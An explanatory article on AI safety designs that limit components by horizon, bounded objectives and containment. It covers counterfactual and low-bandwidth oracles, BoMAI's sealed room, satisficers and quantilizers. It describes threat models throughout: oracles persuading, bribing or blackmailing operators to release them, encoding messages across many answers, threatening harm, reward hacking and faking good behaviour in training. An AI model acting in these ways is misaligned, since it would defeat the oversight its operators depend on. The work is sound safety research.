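# Short-horizon, contained AI components as parts of a safety architecture

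## What short-horizon, bounded and contained mean

Some AI safety researchers propose building useful AI from deliberately limited parts. One AI system might answer a single question and stop, another might look for errors in the answer, and a person might decide what to do with the result. Each AI system in such an arrangement is a component. The architecture consists of the components, the limits on what each may see and do, and the people or systems that combine their outputs. The designers want the whole to do valuable work without any component pursuing large aims of its own in the world.

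A component's horizon is how far into the future outcomes count toward its objective. A bounded objective limits how much the component tries to achieve, and containment limits what it can access or affect. These limits are independent, so an argument for one doesn't support the others.

The designs respond to a worry about AI systems that plan. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that power over people and resources helps with almost any objective. A capable planner with a faulty objective would therefore have reason to seek power that nobody meant to give it. Long-term objectives make this worse because they leave more time to gain power and use it.

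### Horizon

Much of the discussion assumes reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which the trainers add up reward before starting again from zero, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Episodes consist of steps. A step ends when the system receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could take into account in its next action, so one step may be a chess move or the writing of a long report.

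Trainers usually make later rewards count for less than immediate ones. They do this with a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1. If r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, the system learns to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

up to the end of the episode.

Suppose a system must choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later. Action B gives nothing now and a reward of 3 at the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 + 0 × 3 = 0, so the system takes A. With γ = 0.9, A is still worth 1 but B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the system takes B. The choice switches at γ = 1/3. Changing γ changes only the weight the system gives to the next step. The rewards stay the same, and the system may know exactly as much about them in both cases.

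A discount factor of 0 gives a per-step horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA*, a paper on a short-horizon training method, that this amounts to an episode one step long. With a per-episode horizon, which is looser, the system weighs rewards up to the end of the episode and ignores later ones. If the choice between A and B falls on the last step of an episode, B's reward of 3 would arrive in the next episode, so a system with a per-episode horizon and a discount factor of 0.9 takes A. One step earlier, it would have taken B.

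In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger suspects that a per-step horizon would be easier to enforce than a per-episode one, though he reports no experiment. Developers would only have to detect whether a system optimises over several steps at all, whereas enforcing a per-episode horizon would require them to establish how far ahead it looks, which seems much harder. The difference can matter in Hubinger's own proposal, where one model earns reward each time its arguments shift a prediction of what a human will conclude. With a per-step horizon, the model should present everything useful at once, but with a longer one it might do better by releasing its information in small pieces and collecting reward for each.

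The boundaries of an episode can also be unclear. *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith's later report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, separates the "intuitive episode", the unit that developers have decided to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training directly pushes a system to care about consequences. The two often coincide, but developers can't assume that they do. For example, the usual training of language models favours computation that helps predict later words as well as the next one. Developers who called the prediction of a single word an episode might wrongly conclude that nothing pushes the model to prepare for later words.

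Even when its boundary is well drawn, short-horizon training may not produce a system with a short-horizon goal. Short-horizon training reinforces an action only with reward that arrives within a short fixed time, often one step. A trained system has a short-horizon goal if it gives no weight to anything after the current step or episode. The literature calls both "myopic", which causes much confusion. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded in training for the gold coins it gets within ten minutes but learns the goal of getting gold coins over all time. How likely this is remains one of the main disputes about these designs.

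### Bounded objectives and containment

An objective is bounded if a system can fully meet it, or pursues it only to a set degree, so that further effort gains little or nothing. "Keep this tank at least four-fifths full" is bounded, unlike "store as much water as possible". Carlsmith mentions objectives that benefit less from extra resources as one way to narrow the range of situations in which a system would seek power. He adds that developers may fail to instil such objectives for the same reasons they may fail to instil a short horizon.

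Containment places physical, software and informational limits on what a component can affect and through which channels, without changing its objective. For example, a computer without internet access cannot carry out certain kinds of hacking, whatever objective its software has. Carlsmith calls this control over a system's options and distinguishes it from control over its incentives, where the harmful action remains possible but the prospect of detection makes it unattractive.

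Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on a similar separation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defence. The first aims to give the model the right goals through better oversight and training. The second treats the model as an untrusted insider and uses measures around it, such as monitoring and access control, to reduce the harm if its goals are wrong.

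A system can have one of these limits and lack the others. A trading program might try to maximise today's profit with no ceiling, using a large brokerage account and open access to the internet. Its horizon is short, but it could still do serious damage before the markets close. A system that runs a city's waterworks might aim to keep the reservoirs four-fifths full in each of the next fifty years, and might control real pumps, budgets and contracts. Its objective is bounded, but its horizon is long and it is not contained. A theorem-proving program might run on a computer with no network connection and aim to prove as many theorems as it can, with no time limit. It is contained, but its objective is unbounded and its horizon is long, so it could always use more time and more machines.

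Carlsmith cautions that a very capable system can do a lot of harm even in a short time, as the trading program illustrates, and that a time span that is safe today may stop being safe once systems can do more within it. He also treats narrow skill as a separate limit. A system that excels at one kind of scientific research but cannot hack or manipulate people seems much less dangerous than a generalist, and proposals to divide large tasks among many specialised services rely on this difference.

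### Not knowing about the future and not caring about it

A system may take action A because it cannot work out that B yields a reward of 3 at the next step. Or it may predict that reward correctly and give it no weight. An observer who saw only the choice could not tell these cases apart, but they support very different arguments for safety.

A component's inability to reason about the future is a weak basis for a design meant to last, because it tends to disappear as systems improve. It also makes the component less useful, since a component that could not reason about next year could not help anyone plan for it. A component that reasons well about the future, but whose objective covers only its current answer, could write a good ten-year plan if its reward depended on how sound the plan looks to a reader today. Research on this possibility continues. In April 2026, Alex Mallen of the safety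 research group Redwood Research posted work on getting long-term forecasts from short-horizon systems.

Farquhar and colleagues base their case on the system not caring about what happens later. They are concerned with reward hacking, in which a system gets high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. A system trained with their method may "know" how to set up a hack that no human would detect, they write, and still not choose it, because the reward would come from a later action and the system gives later actions no weight when choosing the current one. Such training can still produce behaviour that is coherent over longer stretches. Language models, for example, learn to predict text one small piece at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs.

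The argument is also most vulnerable here. If the system has the knowledge, safety depends on it giving the future no weight, which good behaviour in training does not establish. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes models that form beliefs about what their grader rewards and act on them. Such a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. One would expect a high score in either case.

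### The hope

Deception and power-seeking usually require a system to give up something now for a gain later, so a system that never makes that trade has less reason to do either.

Both follow the same pattern as action B. A system with an aim that its developers would reject might behave well in testing so that they release it. It would then be giving up whatever it could have gained by acting on the aim immediately, for the sake of what it can do after release. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, describes deception in similar terms when discussing agents with a discount factor of 0.

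A short horizon does not protect against deception that is rewarded immediately. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) distinguishes strategic deception from a shallow kind, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer that a person would struggle to check, instead of saying it does not know. If the grader approves of the false answer, the model is rewarded immediately. Flattery can be rewarded in the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method cannot stop a chatbot from telling users what they already believe.

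### Origins and present positions

Proposals for deliberately limiting AI systems took shape between 2012 and 2014. The earlier discussion centred on oracles, AI systems permitted only to answer questions, and on tool AI, software that works out options and leaves the decision to people. In 2014 Paul Christiano, in *Approval directed agents*, proposed a system that does act, but without pursuing a goal in the usual sense. He imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction*, writes the rule as maximising V(a), how good the human operator would consider action a on reflection. Arthur need not rank possible futures himself, because foresight can come from Hugh, who gives higher ratings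 to actions he expects to turn out better.

Arthur's choices then depend heavily on how Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by penalizing excess caution only slightly. If he gives a detour 0.999 when the bridge would have held and 1 when it would have fallen, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.999, and Arthur takes it.

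The drawback of the design is that Arthur does only what looks good to both him and Hugh. In chess, he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano expected to recover much of the lost performance because Hugh's deliberation is mostly hypothetical. Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers, about decisions far too small and numerous for a person to review. Christiano also expected errors to be mild, with a careless overseer producing a half-hearted agent rather than one that works against its users. He doubted whether the agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether anyone could build it without goal-directed reasoning emerging inside it.

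Researchers disagree about how much safety these limits can provide. Farquhar and colleagues hold that short-sighted optimisation removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacks, and that developers need other methods for the rest. Hubinger, in *AI safety via market making*, suspects that almost any approach to safe AI will need some kind of short horizon and a way to verify it. Many people expect short horizons by default, since nothing after an episode earns the system reward; *non myopia stories* records that expectation and several ways it could fail, including a bias in training toward long-term goals. Carlsmith thinks short horizons might well help, but he expects them to be hard to ensure and expects people to want AI systems that pursue long-term objectives anyway. Xu and Hubinger argue that even an agent that gives the future no weight may deceive, because of how it reasons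 about other agents like itself or about where it is in time. Shah and colleagues turn to limits on what the model can reach, because they want protection that still works when its goals are wrong.

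## Boxed systems that are rewarded only for the current question

The designs with the best case for safety combine containment with a short horizon, because neither is enough alone. A sealed computer can still affect the world because people act on what it tells them, and the example of the trading program illustrates why a short horizon is not enough. In the combined designs, the operators seal the system so that it can only answer questions, and they count its reward only up to the end of the current question. They also try to ensure that the system cannot raise that reward by changing the outside world.

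The basic idea predates these designs. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow system. They discussed how to check an oracle's accuracy and secure it physically. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI*, they also considered how an oracle might exploit its users' psychological weaknesses. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, concludes that oracles are "not particularly safe", because people remain vulnerable to traps and manipulation or may come to depend on the oracle. It still rates oracles as strictly safer than AI systems with no such restriction.

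### The pessimistic model

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) tries to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anyone. It assumes that the box is perfect and the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent. The oracle answers a question by choosing one output from o₁, …, oₙ and e. Output e would eventually lead people to release the oracle, whether through persuasion, bribery, blackmail or advice with a side effect nobody noticed. The oracle receives the maximum possible reward if it is released and strictly less for every other output.

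In this model any competent oracle chooses e. Nobody knows how easily a very capable system could manipulate its users, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst, that it can always succeed. They reason that a design that is safe in this case will also be safe with weaker oracles. They also mention informal role-playing experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it. The "oracles" succeeded surprisingly often. This is weak evidence about machines, but it suggests that operators shouldn't rely on their own resolve.

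If the operators switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer and never rewarded it, it would have no reason to choose e, but it would also have no reason to answer correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke's first design keeps this safety and gives the oracle a reason to answer correctly.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke call their design the counterfactual oracle. Each time the oracle answers, a random draw determines what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and then read the answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rorke call an erasure. An automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what actually happened and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

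The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

F is the quantity in question, such as the size of next year's wheat harvest, and o is the oracle's answer. E is the event that the answer is erased. I_E is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the oracle gets no reward for any answer that people read. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the expected value of F.

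A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. If m is the expected value of F, the average score for answering o works out as

−(variance of F) − (m − o)².

The oracle cannot change the variance, which measures how uncertain F is. The other term is never above zero and reaches zero only when o = m, so the best answer is m. Suppose the harvest will be 40 or 60 million tonnes with equal probability. An answer of 50, which is m here, scores −100 in either case. An answer of 60 scores 0 half the time and −400 the other half, an average of −200.

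Since the reward is 0 whenever there is no erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × (the average of S(F, o) when E happens).

P(E) is the probability of an erasure. If it is 1 in 100, the two answers in the harvest example have expected rewards of −1 and −2 instead of −100 and −200, and 50 is still the better answer. The oracle therefore reports E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads its answer. The answer cannot change the value it predicts, because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody sees the answer.

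The oracle now has no incentive to choose output e. If people read e and release the oracle, the episode has already ended with a reward of 0. If an erasure hides e, it persuades nobody, and the automatic process scores it as a forecast, probably poorly.

This argument holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random draw, since it may expect a different reward when its answer is erased than when it is read. After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to another oracle and read that answer. The first oracle might foresee this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read an oracle's answer.

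The operators can ask several questions at once by adding up the scores under a single draw. They can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring rule for such questions, an oracle that names an outcome with probability p and reports p honestly has an expected score of p². An outcome with probability 0.5 earns 0.25 on average and one with probability 0.3 earns 0.09, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome and stating its true probability.

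### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the reward rule on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When a prediction was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted profit.

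Take the company that would earn 6 if the oracle stayed silent. A trained counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Once people read that prediction, the company earns

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8,

so the published forecast is wrong by 1.8. A forecast p that came true after publication would have to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would learn to say 10.5, and saying it would make it so.

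The network learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not on published predictions, as the design implies. A perfectly trained network would underestimate every profitable company's result when the prediction was published, because the company would then earn 30% more than its baseline.

The experiment confirms that a network can learn to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. It doesn't test safety, because a network with a single layer of 128 hidden units that outputs one number can't manipulate anyone. But it does show why someone might accept a forecast that is wrong by 1.8 over a self-fulfilling one, which partly determines what will happen. Here only one number is self-fulfilling and it does no harm, but other questions may have several self-fulfilling answers, and a reward for accuracy doesn't favor the one people would want.

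### What the counterfactual oracle cannot answer

This design cannot be used to predict what will happen once people have read its answer, which is often what they want to know. If a government asks about next year's unemployment and then changes its policy because of the answer, it has learned what unemployment would have been without the answer.

It also works only for questions that an automatic process can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Requests for advice are even harder. If a city asks for a better evacuation plan and an erasure hides the reply, nobody can carry out the plan, so there is no result to score.

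This method also takes time and wastes answers. With an erasure rate of 1 in 100, it takes about a hundred thousand questions to produce a thousand scored examples. The operators can raise the rate, but then they lose more of the answers they wanted to read. They also cannot reward a forecast for 2050 until that year.

### A fixed list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, aims to prevent escape by restricting the oracle's output rather than removing its incentive to escape. The oracle can only choose from a list L of answers that the operators believe to be harmless. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to imagine either word persuading anyone to open the box. For longer answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

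People always read these answers and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. If the question is which of several shares will do best over the next week, the reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of shares on the list and r(o) is the rank that the chosen share reaches. With five shares, picking the best one earns 1, the runner-up earns 0.75 and the worst earns 0. The operators need not write down such a formula in advance. A sufficiently capable oracle could work out what they are likely to approve of, so they could also ask for things they would only recognise on sight.

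The reward must cover a single answer. If it covered twenty yes-or-no questions, the answers could together encode any of 2²⁰ messages, about a million, while the operators would have checked only the words "yes" and "no". An oracle that maximized total reward could accept a low reward on the early questions to spell out something dangerous by the end. A short horizon removes this incentive because the oracle is rewarded only for the current answer. The problem can return if operators split one question among several such oracles and cannot score each part separately.

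The safest questions, such as whether a large number is prime, have answers that don't depend on anyone knowing them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer changes events but not which answer is best. To check for this, they compare the answer that would earn the most reward if the oracle said nothing with the answer that earns the most when people read it.

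The fictional companies show how a question can fail the test. Suppose someone asks which company will earn the most, and being named raises a company's profit by 30% without changing the others' profits. The leader would have earned 25, but a company that would have earned 20 overtakes it by earning 26 if the oracle names it. The oracle could make any of the top six companies the winner by naming it, and any of those six answers would earn full marks. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard questions of this kind as the worst ones to ask, because the oracle's answer determines the outcome more than it describes it.

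Some useful questions have no obvious right answer, even afterwards. If the operators ask the oracle which research project on a list to fund, and then fund only that one, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding another project chosen at random from the list and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The judgement can be entirely subjective. This makes the design useful for much more than forecasting, but the oracle might try to influence the people who judge the projects, and only the shortness of the list limits its ability to do so.

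### BoMAI, an agent in a sealed room

Both oracles give a single answer to each question. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that can hold a long conversation with its operator. They developed the work further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They start from the premise that an ordinary reward-maximising agent, if capable enough, would do best by taking control of whatever supplies its reward and keeping people from interfering.

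BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens and sets all remaining rewards to 0. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward of the current episode alone. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so power outside the room could not increase them.

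Cohen and colleagues sketch a way to physically seal the room. A glass box sits inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure sensors detect a leak, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole apparatus. Cohen and colleagues put the resulting risk to the operator well below that of coal mining. They argue from a few physical assumptions that very little information could get out. They leave open the engineering problem of how to stop vibrations from carrying a signal through the solid support that holds up the inner box.

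### How BoMAI chooses what to believe

BoMAI has to learn how its situation works, so sealing the room is not enough. It begins with a huge set of world-models. Each is a program that takes the history so far and BoMAI's next action, and gives probabilities for the operator's reply and the reward. BoMAI gives every model a starting weight, then raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicted what happened. At the start of each episode, it picks the model with the greatest weight and plans as if that model were true.

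Two models can fit everything BoMAI has ever seen and still lead it to behave very differently. For example, one model might treat the reward as the number the operator enters, while the other treats it as the number stored in a particular memory cell. The two numbers are the same as long as nobody has altered the cell. An agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the box that would later change the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

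BoMAI gives less starting weight to models that need more memory during an episode. Each model has limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Every extra unit of memory within the episode multiplies the model's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs three more units than an otherwise identical one starts with a thousandth of its weight. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens and working out the changes afterwards. If BoMAI plans with such a model, it predicts no benefit from influencing the outside world during the episode.

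BoMAI also has to try things out in order to learn, which could be dangerous if it did so at random. In some episodes a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, therefore chooses all the actions. The probability of handing over an episode is

p = min(1, η × IG),

where IG is the amount BoMAI expects to learn from watching the mentor, about both the world and the mentor's own habits, and η is a positive constant set by the designers. The more BoMAI expects to learn, the more likely it is to call on the mentor.

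### What Cohen and colleagues prove

The competence results assume that BoMAI starts with a nonzero probability on both the true world-model and the mentor's true policy, and that its initial uncertainty is finite. The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because to be sure of including the truth, it would have to simulate something like every computable world.

Given these assumptions, they prove that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite, so the total amount it can expect to learn is also finite. It expects to learn at least p × IG in each episode, and since p is never more than η × IG, this is at least p²/η. If the expected sum of p² were infinite, BoMAI would therefore expect to learn an infinite amount, which is impossible. The mentor's share of the episodes therefore shrinks towards zero, although the theorem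 allows the total number of mentor episodes to grow slowly without limit.

BoMAI also learns to predict accurately what happens when it follows its own plans and when the mentor acts. Its reward per episode therefore eventually comes arbitrarily close to what the mentor would get, or exceeds it. Cohen and colleagues expect it to go far beyond human performance, but they present this as speculation.

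The safety theorem concerns what they call benign world-models. In a benign model, the rewards of an episode don't depend on any outside event that BoMAI's actions in that episode helped to cause. The theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI ends up using only benign models approaches 1. It requires a further assumption, that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. The proof then takes three steps:

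- BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as required.
- If β is small enough, the chosen model very probably also ends up needing no more memory than the true one.
- An accurate model that isn't benign would need more memory than that, so BoMAI's chosen model must be benign.

The memory assumption is plausible, because tracking a room and the world around it seems to take more memory than tracking the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of AI agents trained on simple simulated tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest network among the agents that did better than average and compared its size with the complexity of the task. The networks for the simplest tasks had between 8 and 24 units in their widest layer, while those for the two most complex tasks had 400 and 1,600. This evidence is only loosely related to the assumption,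 because the tasks are separate environments and the assumption compares a room with the same room plus its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues say that they don't claim to settle the matter and that the next step should be a test with one environment contained in another.

### What remains informal

The theorems describe what happens eventually, but they don't specify how many episodes pass before BoMAI becomes safe or how small β has to be. Making β smaller also reduces the true model's starting weight, which weakens the proven limit on the mentor's involvement.

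Cohen and colleagues give an intuitive argument that BoMAI should also be safe before the guarantee applies. It should learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. It should take much longer to form a detailed picture of a world it never observes directly. If so, it will no longer have a reason to affect the outside world by the time it knows enough to be dangerous there. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is "hand-waving", though this part of their argument matters most to anyone who would have to switch the system on.

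Cohen and colleagues define BoMAI's planning rule to add up only the rewards of one episode, so its short horizon is part of the definition and not a result they prove. A developer who trains a neural network on short episodes has no such rule to cite as evidence of a short horizon.

BoMAI's answers may also be wrong, because it is rewarded for convincing the operator, and a correct answer gets more reward only as far as the operator can tell that it is better. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as a dangerous kind of failure, since people can find the mistakes and try again. For example, the operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the previous proposal. This reasoning seems right for a faulty proof but is less convincing for a faulty vaccine, because BoMAI is indifferent to what happens outside the room and could still recommend something harmful that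 looks good to the operator.

"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats one kind of manipulation as more serious, in which BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. The paper answers that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by leaving the room and doing nothing.

Two proposed variants aim at true answers instead of merely convincing ones. One has two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. The other replaces the reward with a test of what the operator has learned. At the end of the episode, the operator estimates how likely some event is, and the agent aims to make that estimate as accurate as possible.

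### People keep the long-term plan

A 2022 post, *An AI-in-a-box success model*, proposes a way to get large benefits from a boxed short-horizon oracle. It argues that more kinds of AI system would be safe as boxed oracles than at large, so developers might be able to build a safe oracle sooner. People would make the long-term plan themselves and divide it into steps. They would ask the oracle only specific technical questions whose answers they can check quickly and without doing anything irreversible.

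Suppose a county wants to restore a polluted lake over twenty years. Its staff decide what a healthy lake means, which streams to clean first and how to pay for the work. They ask the oracle for a program that finds algal blooms in satellite images, and they test it on last summer's images, for which they already have water samples. They also ask for a filter material that removes phosphate from farm runoff, and a laboratory tests a jar of it within a week. The oracle receives its reward if the test succeeds. The staff don't ask it how to manage the lake over the twenty years or release a new species of fish on its advice.

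The post also recommends that operators keep answers short, tell the oracle as little as possible about themselves, and frequently replace it with a fresh copy that remembers nothing. They should run it on a computer cut off from all networks and shielded against radio signals. The post's main concern is that an oracle could still defeat them by proposing plans that look good but contain subtle flaws that serve the oracle. An oracle with no stake in the future would gain little from such flaws, so the post recommends giving the boxed oracle a short horizon.

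However, checking answers outside the room before giving the reward loses part of BoMAI's protection, because BoMAI's operator decides every reward before anything leaves the room. If the county tests the filter outside and gives the reward a week later, the oracle can gain by influencing the laboratory or the people who report its results. The staff could avoid this with the image program by running it on a second computer inside the room. For the filter, they would need a laboratory inside the room, or they would have to accept that the episode includes a week of events in the outside world.

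A common objection is that an oracle with no interest in the future will give poor advice about it. Its plans will impress the people who read them today and fail later, when failure no longer affects its reward. The post accepts that a short-horizon oracle's long-range plans would be unreliable, so it leaves those plans to people. It considers advice on individual steps less of a problem. The oracle has no reason to make a plan fail, so the operators need to make offering something that works the easiest way to please them. Quick tests help because the oracle earns no reward for a proposal that fails them, such as a filter that doesn't work.

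For long-range strategy, the post suggests consulting a different kind of oracle, one that would much rather have its operators stay in control than have another AI system take over. Such an oracle would have a stake in whether the strategy worked, but it might also try to manipulate people, so the post suggests allowing it only very short answers. The short-horizon oracle could then look for faults in those answers.

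A reader objected under the post that it concedes too much, because an oracle that doesn't care about the future can still plan well for it if a good plan earns reward today. This works to the extent that the judges can tell a good plan from a bad one. They may spot a missing budget or an impossible deadline, but the oracle loses no reward for a flaw that nobody could notice for ten years. The reader also knew of no way to verify or enforce this kind of short horizon.

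## Components that pursue a goal only so far

BoMAI gives no weight to anything after the current episode, but it is still designed to maximize reward within the episode. Other designs limit how hard a component pursues its objective, whatever its horizon. Setting a finite target is not enough to impose this limit.

Suppose an AI system in a factory must make exactly one million paperclips. Its objective is worth 1 if the number is right and 0 otherwise, so extra paperclips gain it nothing. But the system can never be certain of the count. If one count leaves it 99% sure, a second count that agrees might make it 99.99% sure. Each further check raises the expected value of the objective, which has no penalty for checking, so a system that maximises it would keep counting. It might also build better sensors, or lock people out of the warehouse in case somebody takes a paperclip. Capping the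 objective therefore doesn't limit the resources the system could use to get closer to the cap.

The designers could penalize the system for the resources it uses, but then they would have to list everything the penalty should cover. It seems simpler to let the system stop once it is 99% sure it has achieved its goal.

### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a threshold, whereas a maximiser looks for the best one. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a satisficer that can stop once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the target is 9, the system can stop without recounting when it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

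Armstrong objects that the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option the satisficer takes. The satisficer could turn itself into a maximiser or build one. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so if any plan meets the threshold, handing the task to a maximiser meets it too. For a system that can rewrite its own code, this may also be easier than carrying out a complicated plan itself. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers have found an exceptionally good way to forbid them from becoming or building maximisers.

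A reader of the post described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he gives her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Another reader replied that Sally could choose her whole strategy in advance without changing her code. She could, but in this case she would then behave like a maximiser anyway.

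The argument is weaker when the satisficer has easier ways to reach its target. For example, it might make a modest request that people are likely to grant, since trying to take control would provoke opposition. Armstrong has shown that a threshold permits the dangerous option, but not that a satisficer would usually take it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives some reason to worry about how satisficers choose. It covers decision rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. In Pac-Man, any such rule will tend to keep Pac-Man alive at first for most reward functions, because more outcomes remain possible while he lives. This holds even for a rule that seeks the lowest reward. It should also hold for a satisficer that picks at random among the options above its threshold, since that rule too depends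 only on expected utility. But "most reward functions" means most of the mathematically possible ones, and developers don't choose theirs at random.

Another option is to penalise the system for overshooting the target. Another reader proposed a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Armstrong replied that this was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. In a later post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, he identifies agents that seem to have no general reason to turn into maximisers. They maximise a function of their expected utility, and that function must not simply rise. For example, an agent that wants its expected output as close as possible to 9 has no use for a maximiser that would make a billion. Satisficers don't belong to this class, because passing the threshold by a huge margin is as good to them as just reaching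 it.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a similar idea into a planning algorithm. The designers specify a range for the expected total, which may cover several quantities, and the agent uses further performance and safety criteria to choose among the plans that fall within it. Those criteria are important because plans with the same expected total can carry very different risks. A plan with equal chances of producing 0 and 18 paperclips has an expected output of 9, as does a plan that reliably produces 9. The algorithm also relies on a model of the environment, so errors in that model can lead to bad plans.

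### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, proposed a more precise way to limit effort, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it behaves more like a maximiser of expected utility.

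A charity might use a component to choose a fundraising letter from 1,000 drafts, each of which its staff would have been equally likely to write. One draft makes a fraudulent claim and would raise more money than any other. A component that maximises donations would certainly send it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 drafts that would raise the most, so its chance of sending the fraudulent letter is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the staff.

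The tenfold increase in this example is the worst that can happen. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which must be zero or more. Nobody needs to know what c is. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 1. The probability P(a) that it takes action a is therefore γ(a)/q for the actions it keeps and 0 for the others, apart from a partial share for any action on the boundary. In every case,

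P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under γ.

If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance. With q = 0.01 the limit is 1 in 10,000.

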